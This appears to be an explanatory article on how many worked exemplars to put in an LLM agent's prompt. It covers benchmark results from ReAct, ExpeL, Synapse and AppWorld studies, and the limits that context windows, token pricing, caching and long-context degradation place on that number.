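# How the number of in-context exemplars affects LLM agents, and how context limits constrain it

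## Exemplars in an agent's prompt and the three ways of counting them

An LLM agent is a large language model (LLM) that acts in an environment such as a website, a set of phone apps or a simulated house. It works over many steps, reading the result of each action before choosing the next. Developers can include worked examples of similar tasks in the agent's prompt, the text the model receives as input. These examples are called exemplars, though many papers call them "demonstrations" or "shots". An agent with no exemplars in its prompt works zero-shot.

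Models process text in tokens, which are often only part of a word, and every model has a context window, the largest number of tokens it can take into account in one call. Exemplars share that window with the instructions and the record of the task in progress. How many are worth including therefore depends on their effect on the agent's success, the space they take up, and how much money they cost.

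### The agent loop

Many agents run a loop that goes back to *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022). The model writes a thought, which is free-text reasoning that has no effect on the environment, and then an action in a format the environment can execute. A program outside the model carries out the action and adds the resulting text, the observation, to the end of the prompt. The model reads the whole prompt again and continues until it finishes the task or reaches a step limit. In the paper's notation, the model picks action a_t based on the context c_t = (o_1, a_1, …, o_{t−1}, a_{t−1}, o_t), which is everything it has observed and done so far. This list also includes thoughts, which are treated as actions. On question-answering tasks the ReAct agent thinks before every action, while on long household tasks the model chooses when to think.

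A trajectory is the full record of one attempt, with thoughts, actions and observations in order. The shortened one below comes from the ReAct prompts, and its task is to put a clean lettuce on the dining table.

| Step | Thought | Action | Observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Find a lettuce, wash it, put it on the table. Start with the fridge. | go to fridge 1 | It is closed. |
| 2 | | open fridge 1 | A cup, an egg, two potatoes |
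| 3 | | go to diningtable 1 | Sixteen objects, one of them a lettuce |
| 4 | Found it. Take it. | take lettuce 1 from diningtable 1 | The agent holds the lettuce. |
| 5 | Now wash it. | go to sinkbasin 1 | An apple, a ladle, a spoon, a tomato |
| 6 | | clean lettuce 1 with sinkbasin 1 | The lettuce is clean. |
| 7 | Now put it on the table. | go to diningtable 1 | Fifteen objects |
| 8 | | put lettuce 1 in/on diningtable 1 | The lettuce is on the table. |

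The unsuccessful trip to the fridge belongs in the record because it shows a reader or a model how to search a room when the object is not in the first place they look.

Researchers compare agents by success rate, the share of a benchmark's tasks that the agent completes according to the benchmark's own check. Four benchmarks recur in work on exemplars:

- ALFWorld, the source of the lettuce task, is a text version of a simulated house for which Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues (2020), in *ALFWorld*, provided six types of chore, 3,553 training games and 134 test games in unfamiliar rooms.
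- ScienceWorld, which Wang, Jansen and colleagues (2022) introduced in *ScienceWorld*, is a ten-room text environment with 30 kinds of elementary-school science task, such as finding out whether a metal fork conducts electricity.
- AppWorld consists, according to *ProST* (2025), of 750 tasks in nine simulated everyday apps, among them Gmail, Spotify and Venmo, which the agent operates by writing code.
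- WebArena, from Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *WebArena*, has 812 tasks on working copies of a shop, a forum, a code-hosting site and a content-management system.

These benchmarks are still in use. *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* (2026) uses ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, and *Compiling Agent Traces into Typed Workflows for Cheaper and Faster Execution* (2026) uses AppWorld, whose tests also catch collateral damage (changes the task did not require).

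### In-context learning, and why an agent's exemplars are long

A language model can learn a new task from a few examples in its prompt while its weights (the numbers learned in training) stay the same, which is called in-context learning. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) write the standard prompt as q_1 a_1 … q_k a_k q_*, which is k questions with their answers, followed by a new question for the model to answer. Their survey, *In-context Learning with Retrieved Demonstrations for Language Models*, found that more examples generally help, but each additional one tends to help less. They also name the context window as a barrier for tasks with long inputs.

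For an agent, the input is nearly always long. The ReAct paper gives the same examples from FEVER, a dataset of claims to check against Wikipedia, both as question-answer pairs and as trajectories. One claim is that the series *Stranger Things* is set in Bloomington, Indiana. As a question-answer pair, the example is eight words long, consisting of the claim and the word "REFUTES". As a trajectory, it is about a hundred words long, because it adds a thought, a Wikipedia search, the paragraph that the search returned and a second thought before the final answer. The full lettuce trajectory is about 450 words long, and roughly two thirds of those are text from the environment, mostly lists of cabinets and kitchenware.

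The short form would be useless for the lettuce task, because a pair that gave only the request and the final state of the kitchen would not show which commands exist, what the environment's replies look like, or that washing comes before placing. An agent's exemplar has to include the steps of the procedure and the observations that come with them.

### k, pool size and tokens

Three different numbers can describe how many exemplars an agent has, and papers do not always keep them apart.

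The number of exemplars the model sees in one call is k. Those exemplars come from a stored collection called the pool, which can be far larger than k. The number of tokens they occupy depends on k and on the length of each exemplar. Going from two exemplars to four of the same length doubles the tokens, while halving the length of each exemplar lets k double within the same number of tokens. Growing the pool from a hundred trajectories to ten thousand adds no tokens, but it makes the pool more likely to hold a close match for the current task.

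The three counts differ even in ReAct's small ALFWorld set-up. The pool held three hand-written trajectories for each type of chore, k was 2, and the exemplars took up two trajectories' worth of the prompt. A claim that an agent "improves with more examples" could refer to any of the three. *ExpeL* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2023) shows success on a question-answering benchmark rising with the amount of experience the agent had gathered, which is the size of the pool. On this benchmark, k was set to 6.

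The number k counts exemplars per call. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of agent memory, distinguishes systems that retrieve stored material once, when the task starts, from systems that retrieve again during the task. An agent with k = 2 that retrieves again at every step may see a dozen different exemplars before it finishes, although no single call contains more than two.

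### Similarity retrieval

Once the pool is larger than k, something has to choose. The most common method is similarity retrieval, which picks the stored items whose embeddings lie closest to that of the current task. An embedding is a list of numbers, usually several hundred, that a separate model computes from a text in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity:

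cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Here a · b is the sum of the products of matching entries, and |a| is the length of the vector a, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The result is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

Suppose the new task is to put a clean tomato on the countertop, its embedding is (2, 1, 0), and the pool holds three finished tasks. The embeddings are invented and have only three entries each.

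| Stored task | Embedding | Cosine similarity to the new task |
|---|---|---|
| Put a clean lettuce on the dining table | (4, 1, 1) | 0.95 |
| Put a hot potato in the fridge | (1, 3, 0) | 0.71 |
| Look at a book under the desk lamp | (0, 1, 3) | 0.14 |

For the lettuce task, the sum of products is 2×4 + 1×1 + 0×1 = 9. The lengths are √5 and √18, whose product is about 9.49, and 9 / 9.49 ≈ 0.95. With k = 1, the agent sees the lettuce trajectory, which is what it needs. With k = 2, it also sees how to heat a potato. Increasing k adds exemplars from further down the ranking, so each one tends to be less relevant than the one before, unless the pool is big enough to hold several close matches.

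Embeddings measure how alike two descriptions are, not whether one solution helps with the other. "Put a hot tomato on the countertop" differs from the new task by one word, but it requires the microwave instead of the sink.

### ReAct: a handful of fixed exemplars

Yao and colleagues wrote their exemplars by hand and kept them fixed. They used six on HotpotQA (questions that require combining facts from several Wikipedia pages), three on FEVER, two on ALFWorld and one on WebShop (a simulated online shop). Their main model was Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM. With two exemplars, the best ReAct prompt solved 71% of the 134 ALFWorld test games, against 37% for the best version of an agent trained by imitation on about 100,000 expert trajectories per task type.

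Yao and colleagues state in a single footnote, without figures, that more exemplars did not improve performance on HotpotQA and FEVER. In their conclusion, however, they say that harder tasks with many possible actions need more demonstrations, which can easily exceed the input limit. Their paper set the pattern for agent prompts, but it tested the effect of k only in passing, and only on its question-answering and fact-checking tasks.

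On ALFWorld, Yao and colleagues varied the choice and order of exemplars while holding k constant. They built all six ordered pairs from the three trajectories for each type of chore. With the six resulting prompts, the model solved between 48% and 71% of the games, and 57% on average. The standard error of a single score over 134 games is about four points, so the 23-point gap between the best and worst prompts is more than noise. The choice and order of trajectories therefore mattered a great deal. The average is fairer to quote than the best score, since nobody could have known in advance which pair would do best.

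Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, pushed the choice further. ReAct had always matched the exemplars to the type of chore, so that an agent with something to heat saw two heating tasks. Verma and colleagues broke that match and measured success on ALFWorld with four models available in spring 2024:

| Model | Two exemplars of the same type | One same, one different | Two of a different type | Six, one of each type |
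|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 27.6% | 28.3% | 1.6% | 32% |
| GPT-3.5 Instruct | 44.7% | 17.9% | 5.2% | did not fit |
| GPT-4 | 23.3% | 16.6% | 0% | 23.3% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 56.6% | 60% | 6.6% | 50% |

Every model did far worse when no exemplar matched the task, even though the chores share most of their actions. This was true even of closely related tasks. GPT-3.5 Instruct fell from 52% to 9% when the exemplars showed how to place one object and the task was to place two. Verma and colleagues conclude that the models imitate the nearest example more than they reason from it.

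Their last column also happens to be an early test of k. It compares better with the second column than with the first, because the six-exemplar prompt and the second column's prompt each contain one exemplar of the right type, while the standard prompt in the first column contains two. k rises from 2 to 6 between the second column and the last. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 gained a little, and Claude 3 Opus lost ten points. GPT-4 and Opus each faced only 60 tasks, so their changes amount to four and six tasks. The four additional exemplars of the wrong type neither clearly helped nor clearly hurt, and they overflowed GPT-3.5 Instruct's context window.

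The results in the two papers also depend heavily on the model. A 2022 version of GPT-3 solved 78.4% of the ALFWorld games with ReAct's best prompt, while GPT-4 scored 23.3% in the later test with the standard ReAct prompts.

### ExpeL: retrieving past successes

If the match between exemplar and task matters so much, an agent should get different exemplars for each task, as Zhao and colleagues' earlier agent, ExpeL, does. ExpeL first works through a set of training tasks, retrying each up to three times and writing a reflection on every failure before it tries again. It stores its successful trajectories in a pool. For each new task, it embeds the task description and retrieves the k successes with the highest inner product (which gives the same ranking as cosine similarity when all vectors have length 1). It also receives a list of general lessons that GPT-4 extracted from the stored successes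 and failures. On ALFWorld, k was 2, the same as in ReAct.

With GPT-3.5 Turbo as the acting model, ReAct's fixed exemplars solved 40% of the ALFWorld tasks. Successes chosen at random from the pool solved 42.5%, and the full ExpeL agent solved 59%. Part of ExpeL's gain comes from its lessons, but retrieval without them still solved 54.5%, twelve points more than random choice. Retrieval and random choice used the same k and the same kind of exemplar, so the difference between them comes from the selection.

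The advantage was much smaller on HotpotQA, where retrieval alone raised the agent's score from 28% to 31% and the lessons alone raised it to 36%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that household chores depend on specific sequences of actions, which a past trajectory supplies directly, while question answering depends more on general habits of analysis.

Zhao and colleagues also tried retrieving during the task, by looking for trajectories with a reasoning step similar to the agent's latest one. This gave 48.5% on ALFWorld, better than random selection but worse than choosing exemplars once by task description, possibly because the exemplars kept changing as the agent worked. Even at k = 2, some prompts exceeded the standard GPT-3.5 Turbo window while the agent was gathering experience, and they had to switch to the 16,000-token version to finish them.

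## How the context window and token cost limit the number of exemplars

In Zhao and colleagues' ExpeL experiments, the prompts that overflowed GPT-3.5 Turbo's context window held only two exemplars each. The number of exemplars that fit can be calculated from the size of the window and the length of everything else in it.

### The hard limit

Let W be the context window in tokens. The instructions take S tokens, and R tokens have to stay free for the model's output. If each step adds h tokens, the record of the current task reaches about T·h tokens after T steps. With k exemplars of L tokens each, everything fits as long as S + R + T·h + k·L ≤ W, and therefore

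k ≤ (W − S − R − T·h) / L

rounded down to a whole number. For a window of 200,000 tokens, with S = R = 5,000, 50 steps and 1,500 tokens per step, the space left for exemplars is 200,000 − 5,000 − 5,000 − 75,000 = 115,000 tokens. The table shows what fits into that space, and into the 915,000 tokens that a million-token window would leave.

| Exemplar | Length L | Largest k, W = 200,000 | Largest k, W = 1,000,000 |
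|---|---|---|---|
| Very long trajectory, as some coding agents produce | 105,000 | 1 | 8 |
| Medium-length trajectory | 10,000 | 11 | 91 |
| Distilled record (a short text that keeps the lesson and drops the log) | 270 | 425 | 3,388 |

Both window sizes are in use. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* lists 500,000 or a million tokens for recent models and 200,000 for the rest. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* lists a million tokens for that model, with at most 128,000 of output. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens, of which the input can fill 922,000. The remaining 128,000 is the model's maximum output, so R is far larger than in the example. For the same 50-step task, GPT-6 Astra has room for 84 exemplars of 10,000 tokens.

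A developer has to choose the number of exemplars, k, before knowing how many steps a task will take. With 11 exemplars in the 200,000-token window, the agent runs out of room after step 53. A 100-step task leaves room for four exemplars.

L also depends on h, because an unshortened exemplar from a task of the same kind is about as long as the current record, so L ≈ T·h. The formula then gives k ≤ (W − S − R) / (T·h) − 1, which is about 1.5 in the example, so only one full-length exemplar fits. Eleven fit only if they come from much shorter tasks or have been shortened. Shorter observations reduce the length of both the exemplars and the agent's own record.

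### Synapse: shortening what the agent reads

Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Synapse* that the HTML of a single web page could fill a model's entire context. Their agent therefore used state abstraction, which cuts each page down to the parts that matter for the task before it enters the trajectory.

They cleaned the pages in two ways. When several pages fitted into the prompt, they showed the model example raw pages, each paired with its cleaned version, followed by the current page, which the model then cleaned. When pages were too long for this, as in a flight-booking task, they showed the model task descriptions paired with parsing code. The model then wrote code for the new task, and a program ran it on the raw page to produce a shorter version. If the code failed, the model cleaned the page without examples.

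Zheng and colleagues tested the agent with GPT-3.5 on MiniWoB++, a set of small simulated computer tasks. Its success rate averaged 99.2% across 64 tasks, using demonstrations from 48 of them. It was the first agent to solve the flight-booking task by prompting alone. On one e-mail task, state abstraction raised the success rate from 52% to 100%.

On Mind2Web, a collection of human demonstrations on real websites, Synapse outperformed an earlier agent, MindAct, while keeping far fewer page elements. MindAct kept the 50 elements that a ranking model considered most relevant, whereas Synapse kept five from the current page and three from each earlier page. The element the agent needed survived this filter only 53% of the time, down from 86%, yet the share of correct steps on familiar websites rose from 17.4% to 25.2%. Some of that gain may have come from dropping MindAct's multiple-choice format.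 Using whole trajectories as exemplars raised the share to 29.2%, and choosing them by similarity retrieval raised it to 30.6%. On websites from unfamiliar domains, retrieval added only 0.2 points because the pool held nothing close to those tasks. Even the full agent completed only 2.4% of whole tasks on familiar websites.

The larger version of GPT-3.5 had a context window of 16,000 tokens. A window of a million tokens can hold many web pages, or even the 512 expert episodes that the LMAct experiment put into one prompt. With a window that large, token cost often limits the number of exemplars before the window does.

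### The cost of rereading exemplars

The model processes the whole prompt again at every step, so a 10,000-token exemplar adds 10,000 × 50 = 500,000 billed input tokens over a 50-step task.

Prompt caching reduces this cost. The provider stores the computation for the beginning of a prompt and reuses it when the next prompt begins with exactly the same text. OpenAI charges 1.25 times the normal input price for writing GPT-6 Astra's prompts to the cache and 0.1 times for reading them, and the standard multipliers in Anthropic's *Prompt caching* are the same. The exemplar is written once and read 49 times, which costs as much as

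10,000 × 1.25 + 49 × 10,000 × 0.1 = 12,500 + 49,000 = 61,500

normal input tokens, about an eighth of the uncached cost. Some models have an even larger discount. Anthropic charges 0.05 times the input price for cache reads on Claude Opus 5.5 and 0.025 times on Claude Fable 5.2. In dollars, with the price of the smaller GPT-6 Luna from OpenAI, the 10,000-token exemplar costs the following over 50 steps:

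| Model | Input price per million tokens | Without caching | With caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $10.00 | $5.00 | $0.62 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8.00 | $4.00 | $0.20 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4.00 | $2.00 | $0.15 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.05 | $0.006 |

At the standard multipliers, the instructions and the agent's own record in the 50-step example cost the equivalent of about 299,000 input tokens, so one exemplar adds a fifth to the input bill and eleven more than triple it. An exemplar can offset its cost if it helps the agent finish sooner. In this example, it does so when the task takes 43 steps instead of 50, even without counting the savings on output tokens.

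Caching only works while the beginning of the prompt stays identical. Anthropic's cache entries also expire after five minutes without use, so an agent that waits ten minutes for a test run pays to write its whole prompt again. Developers can write entries that last an hour for twice the normal input price. The need for identical text matters even more for agents that choose new exemplars at every step, as many snippet methods do when they use a few consecutive steps cut from a trajectory to guide a single decision.

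If the changing exemplars come before the agent's record in the prompt, every change also invalidates the cache for the record. With 10,000 tokens of exemplars, the exemplars and record together then cost about 2.3 million tokens over the 50 steps, compared with 330,000 when the exemplars stay fixed. Moving the changing exemplars to the end of the prompt, after the record, reduces the cost to about 770,000.

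Long prompts can also raise the price per token. OpenAI doubles GPT-6 Astra's input and cache prices for any request with more than 272,000 input tokens. In May 2026 Google doubled the input price of Gemini 3.1 Pro above 200,000 tokens, and Anthropic charges five times as much for Claude Haiku 5.5 above 100,000. To stay below these thresholds through all 50 steps, the example agent could use at most 19 exemplars of 10,000 tokens with GPT-6 Astra, although 84 fit in the context window, and at most two with Claude Haiku 5.5.

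Anthropic recommends caching to include 20 or more examples of good answers, where developers would often include one or two. It gives no measurements, and the advice is about detailed instruction sets in general. Caching makes 20 short examples cheap, but they help only if the model uses them well.

### How well models use long prompts

Models tend to use a long prompt less well than a short one. *Lost in the Middle* (Liu et al., 2023) showed that models find a fact more easily near the beginning or end of a prompt than in the middle. *General Decision Models* (2026) found the same pattern in three newer models: DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GLM-5.3 and Jev, which picks from a fixed set of decisions. All three became less accurate as prompts grew from 4,000 to 16,000 tokens, and they were least accurate when the relevant sentence was near the middle.

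The strongest models can now find a fact in a long prompt easily, but they have more trouble with tasks that resemble learning from exemplars. *LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 models on prompts of 8,000 to 512,000 tokens. Some of its tasks require pattern learning, which means inferring a rule from many observations. In one, the model reads a long history of a top chess player's games and predicts the player's next move in a new position. Although more observations should make such tasks easier, scores improved only sometimes at moderate lengths and fell at long ones. Across pattern learning and tasks that involve tracking a changing state, some models lost up to 80% of their score between 8,000 and 128,000 tokens. At 512,000 tokens, models such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 were nearly perfect at finding facts, but many models barely beat simple guessing strategies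 on pattern learning.

A model's performance on long prompts depends on the difficulty of the task as well as the length of the prompt. In *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026), several frontier models of early 2026 did well on simple tasks in prompts of 128,000 tokens and more, but their scores collapsed on harder tasks.

The evidence is mixed on how much context length itself harms agents. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (2026) followed four flagship models through long web searches. The models often gave up or offered hesitant wrong answers long before the window was full, and methods that kept the context shorter got them to explore further. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), however, the number of steps mattered more than the number of tokens. The experiment compared agents on tasks of 2 to 32 steps with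 their natural record, a compressed record or a padded one. Each doubling of the steps multiplied the odds of success by about 0.64 with the natural record, 0.67 with padding and 0.50 with compression. Padding lowered success overall but did not make the decline steeper, while compression did. Exemplars resemble the padding because they add the same text to every call.

### Length or competition

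What the additional tokens contain may explain much of this. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, starts from attention, the mechanism by which a model weights the parts of its prompt. The weight on a relevant piece of text is

a* = e^(s*) / (e^(s*) + Σ e^(s_j))

where s* is the score of the relevant text and the s_j are the scores of everything else. Suppose the relevant text scores 5 and a thousand unrelated tokens score −3 each. Then a* is 0.75. A thousand more unrelated tokens lower it to 0.60, but just two near-copies of the relevant text, also scoring 5, would have lowered it to 0.30. (These scores are invented for illustration.)

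Liu hid statements such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" in prompts and filled the remaining space with either neutral text or similar statements. With neutral text, a 1.5-billion-parameter model answered 96% to 100% of the questions correctly in prompts of up to 32,000 tokens. With similar statements, its accuracy was between 11% and 21% at 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. Statements that gave a different code for the same word caused most of the drop. Statements that shared only the sentence pattern lowered accuracy only slightly in prompts of up to 2,048 tokens. Liu tested five small models, with at most 3 billion parameters, on one artificial task, so the sizes of these effects may not carry over to large models.

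If the same holds for agents, an exemplar is riskier than neutral text, because retrieval picks exemplars that resemble the current task. An exemplar in which the lettuce is on the dining table could mislead an agent whose lettuce is in the fridge, while an exemplar about heating a potato would be less likely to mislead it.

### Padding a good prompt

*Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, November 2026) found an effect of this kind with exemplars. The paper tested Ministral 3 8B, a small open model, on competition mathematics problems, with solutions to other problems as exemplars. Some exemplars were chosen at random, and others were retrieved by similarity from problems the model had sometimes failed. The retrieved solutions were about three times as long as the random ones.

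| Exemplars | k | Average prompt length (tokens) | Accuracy | Answered an exemplar's question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | | 87.5% | |
| Random | 3 | 3,859 | 68.1% | 15.1% |
| Retrieved | 1 | 3,807 | 68.5% | 14.9% |
| Retrieved | 3 | 11,112 | 26.5% | 64.3% |

At about the same prompt length, one long exemplar and three short ones gave the same accuracy. With three long exemplars, the model gave the answer to one of the exemplars instead of the actual problem in almost two thirds of cases. This model did worse with any exemplars than with none, but Gemma 4 E4B, a model of similar size, improved from 67.7% to 77.9% on the same problems with three random exemplars.

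Zhang and colleagues then tested whether the longer exemplars hurt because of their length or because they were worse examples. For each of 318 problems, they wrote a paraphrase with the same underlying solution to serve as a nearly ideal exemplar. With one such exemplar, accuracy was well above that of prompts with no exemplars or unrelated ones. They then lengthened this prompt by either repeating the ideal exemplar or adding exemplars from unrelated problems. Both kinds of padding improved the results further at first. As the prompt kept growing, accuracy fell below that of the prompt with no exemplars, even when the padding consisted only of copies of the ideal exemplar.

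Zhang and colleagues conclude that length alone can outweigh the benefit of a good exemplar, but their control does not fully isolate length. It holds exemplar quality constant, but each repetition adds another question that looks like the real one, and their earlier result shows a model answering the wrong question. Liu's neutral filler, which contains no such question, did no harm at 32,000 tokens. Models mistaking exemplars for the task could explain both findings, though neither experiment tests this directly.

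These were single-answer mathematics problems. Zhang and colleagues also tested three small models on AppWorld, with three random successful trajectories as exemplars. Success rates were 22% to 26% without exemplars and rose by 1.4 to 2.0 percentage points with them. Results varied by about two to four points between runs, so this is weak evidence of a benefit and no evidence of a collapse.

### Many short exemplars or a few long ones

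When space is limited, a developer can fill it with a few long exemplars or many short ones. Perez, Gabín and Parapar measured this trade-off in *The ROI of Small Examples* (November 2026). They sorted possible exemplars into four groups by length and filled prompts from one group at a time, up to a fixed token budget. They tested six models from the Qwen 3, Phi-4 and Gemma 3 families and averaged each result over five random draws.

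The main test used *Beat the AI*, a set of reading-comprehension questions that people wrote to defeat question-answering systems, and limited the whole prompt to 4,000 tokens. The scores below are F1 scores, which measure the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one from 0 to 100. The number in brackets is how many exemplars gave the best score in each group.

| Model | Zero-shot | Shortest exemplars (48–84 tokens) | Longest exemplars (452–487 tokens) |
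|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 30B | 56.4 | 67.9 (k = 51) | 63.0 (k = 4) |
| Qwen 3 4B | 38.4 | 59.5 (k = 56) | 47.0 (k = 7) |
| Phi-4 | 42.4 | 66.0 (k = 51) | 48.2 (k = 8) |
| Phi-4-mini | 44.0 | 58.0 (k = 55) | 54.6 (k = 7) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.6 | 68.5 (k = 48) | 64.0 (k = 7) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 38.4 | 60.0 (k = 41) | 56.8 (k = 7) |

The shortest exemplars scored highest for every model, 3 to 18 points above the longest. The paper's table lists the same zero-shot score, 38.38, for Qwen 3 4B and Gemma 3 4B, which may be a copying error. Such an error would affect their gains over zero-shot but not the comparison between short and long exemplars.

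The advantage shrank when the exemplars were long. On Natural Questions, where the model answers from Wikipedia articles, exemplars were about 500 to 7,500 tokens long and the budget was 30,000 tokens. The shortest group was best for three of the four models with a large enough window. Gemma 3 4B did best with a single medium-length exemplar and generally got worse as Perez and colleagues filled more of the budget, while the other models' scores levelled off or fluctuated. On a third dataset, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, one of the two shorter groups was best for five of the six models. The best settings used from 1 to 55 exemplars and scored 2 to 7 points above zero-shot.

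All three tasks ask for a single answer, and none involves an agent acting over many steps. Perez and colleagues could therefore pick examples with shorter texts that were still complete, each with its question, passage and answer. Complete agent exemplars of 50 tokens hardly exist, because a trajectory can only get that short by losing actions or observations. They also drew their exemplars at random within each length group. With similarity retrieval, the fiftieth short exemplar would probably add less than it did in their experiment.

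## AppWorld: none, one or two full trajectories

When each exemplar is a full trajectory, the practical choice is often none, one or two. *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Language Model Agents* (Gupta, Singh and colleagues, 2025) measures the benefits and drawbacks of each choice on AppWorld.

An AppWorld agent operates apps by writing short pieces of Python code that call their API functions. There are 457 of these functions, and the agent can look up which ones an app has and how to call them. One example task is to request $13 on Venmo from a friend called Stacy, with a note about yesterday's meal. The agent has to find the right functions, log in, find Stacy's account and send the request.

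Gupta and colleagues ran GPT-4o (the August 2024 version) in a ReAct loop of up to 50 steps. Most of their results come from AppWorld's "test-normal" set of 168 tasks. The "test-challenge" set has 417 harder tasks that use apps not found in the training tasks.

### Building the pool automatically

AppWorld has 147 training and development tasks, but it has no agent trajectories for them. Writing so many by hand would take too long, so Gupta and colleagues had the agent produce them:

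1. Take a task that the agent has not solved yet, and find the most similar task among those it has solved.
2. Let the agent attempt the new task with that solved trajectory in its prompt.
3. Run AppWorld's checks on the result. If they all pass, add the trajectory to the pool, where the next task can already use it.
4. Go through the remaining tasks again, up to a set number of rounds.

The agent solved 141 of the 147 tasks this way. AppWorld groups its tasks into scenarios of three variants, which share a template and differ in details such as names or amounts. Once the agent had solved one variant, it had a close match for the other two.

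The method needs an automatic check of success, which many real tasks lack. The checks also cover only the final state and the answer, so a stored trajectory can include detours.

### Choosing exemplars singly or as a set

Gupta and colleagues compared five ways of choosing exemplars. The first used the same trajectory for every task, which the benchmark's creators had written by hand. The second drew at random from the pool. The other three compared the new task's description with the stored ones, using cosine similarity, BERTScore-Recall (BSR) or Set-BSR.

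Cosine similarity compresses each description into a single embedding. BSR keeps one embedding for every token, computed in the context of its sentence. It is defined as

BSR(x, z) = Σ_i w_i · max_j (x_i · z_j)

where x is the new task description, z is a stored one, x_i and z_j are the embeddings of their tokens, and the weights w_i add up to 1. For each token of the new description, BSR finds the most similar token in the stored one and then averages these best matches. The stored description loses nothing for containing additional material, which is why the measure is a form of recall.

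BSR still scores each stored task separately. Gupta, Gardner and Singh (2023), in *Coverage-based Example Selection for In-Context Learning*, extended it to score a whole set Z of exemplars:

Set-BSR(x, Z) = Σ_i w_i · max_{z in Z} max_j (x_i · z_j)

The score now uses each token's best match anywhere in the set, so a second exemplar raises the score only if it covers something the first covers poorly.

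The example is a calendar request, "Add a meeting with Jim and his manager for tomorrow", which the model has to turn into a command. The table splits the request into four parts and scores each stored request on how well it covers them. The scores are invented, and all four parts have equal weight.

| Stored request | Meeting | Jim | His manager | Tomorrow | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: Add a meeting with Jim tomorrow | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.80 |
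| B: Add an appointment with Jim for tomorrow | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.78 |
| C: Schedule a meeting with Doug and his boss for next week | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.73 |
| A and B together | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.80 |
| A and C together | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.98 |

Ranking the requests individually selects A and B, which are near-duplicates and don't show how to find someone's manager. In the paper's example, a model given two such requests wrote a command that didn't look up the manager, but it included the look-up when given a complementary pair.

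Scoring every possible set would take too long for a large pool, so the algorithm builds the set greedily. It takes the exemplar with the best coverage, then repeatedly adds the one that raises the set's coverage most. If no exemplar raises coverage further, the algorithm starts a new set to fill the remaining places. For k = 1, Set-BSR and BSR pick the same exemplar.

On language tasks that require combining familiar parts in new ways, Set-BSR beat cosine similarity by 17 points on average with Codex, an OpenAI model. Agent tasks often require such combinations too. For example, a request to collect money from several friends may need one trajectory that finds people in the contacts and another that sends payment requests.

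### Success with zero, one and two trajectories

The table gives Gupta and colleagues' results on the 168 normal tasks. "Repeated success" is the share of tasks the agent solved in multiple runs, and "all variants" is the share of scenarios in which it solved all three variants.

| Exemplars | k | Success rate | Repeated success | All variants | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 35.1% | 22.0% | 15.2% | 21.9 |
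| Fixed, hand-written | 1 | 50.6% | 40.5% | 30.4% | 14.6 |
| Random | 1 | 58.9% | 43.5% | 37.5% | 14.8 |
| Cosine similarity | 1 | 64.0% | 57.1% | 44.6% | 13.4 |
| BSR | 1 | 61.0% | 52.4% | 44.6% | 13.5 |
| Random | 2 | 58.9% | 45.8% | 33.9% | 13.8 |
| Cosine similarity | 2 | 63.7% | 57.1% | 44.6% | 12.6 |
| BSR | 2 | 64.9% | 59.5% | 50.0% | 12.2 |
| Set-BSR | 2 | 65.8% | 61.3% | 53.6% | 11.5 |

A single trajectory accounts for nearly all of the improvement in success. The hand-written one added 15.5 points, and a random trajectory from the agent's own pool added another 8.3. Gupta and colleagues describe the hand-written trajectory as simplified, so it may have shown less of what real tasks involve. Choosing a similar trajectory instead of a random one added 2 to 5 more points.

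That last gain is small compared with the one on ALFWorld's household tasks, where retrieved exemplars beat random ones by twelve points in the ExpeL experiments. In Verma and colleagues' ALFWorld tests, exemplars of the wrong type were almost useless. A random AppWorld trajectory probably helps because much of the work is the same in every task: looking up functions, logging in, and marking the task as complete.

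The second trajectory made little difference to success. It added nothing with random choice, lowered success by 0.3 points with cosine similarity and raised it by 3.9 points with BSR. The best pair beat the best single trajectory by 1.8 points, or three tasks out of 168. The standard error of a success rate near 64% on 168 tasks is

√(0.64 × 0.36 / 168) ≈ 0.037

or 3.7 points. The difference between two such scores is even less certain, unless the two agents mostly succeed and fail on the same tasks. Only the BSR result reaches one standard error, so the experiment does not show that a second trajectory raises success. It does not rule out a gain of a few points either.

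In *Agentic Context Engineering*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) later went far beyond two exemplars, giving a DeepSeek-V3.1 agent as many of the training examples as its context window could hold. Its success rate rose from 63.7% to 64.3% on the normal tasks, a gain of one task, and from 41.5% to 46.0% on the challenge tasks. The exemplars were included to fill the window and were the same for every task, so the experiment did not test the effect of many well-matched trajectories.

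### Reliability and steps

Exemplars improved consistency more than they improved average success. Two trajectories chosen by Set-BSR beat the fixed trajectory by 15.2 points on average success rate, 20.8 on repeated success and 23.2 on the share of scenarios with all variants solved. The rate of repeated success was 63% of the average success rate without exemplars and 93% with the Set-BSR pair, so with the pair the agent solved mostly the same tasks each time.

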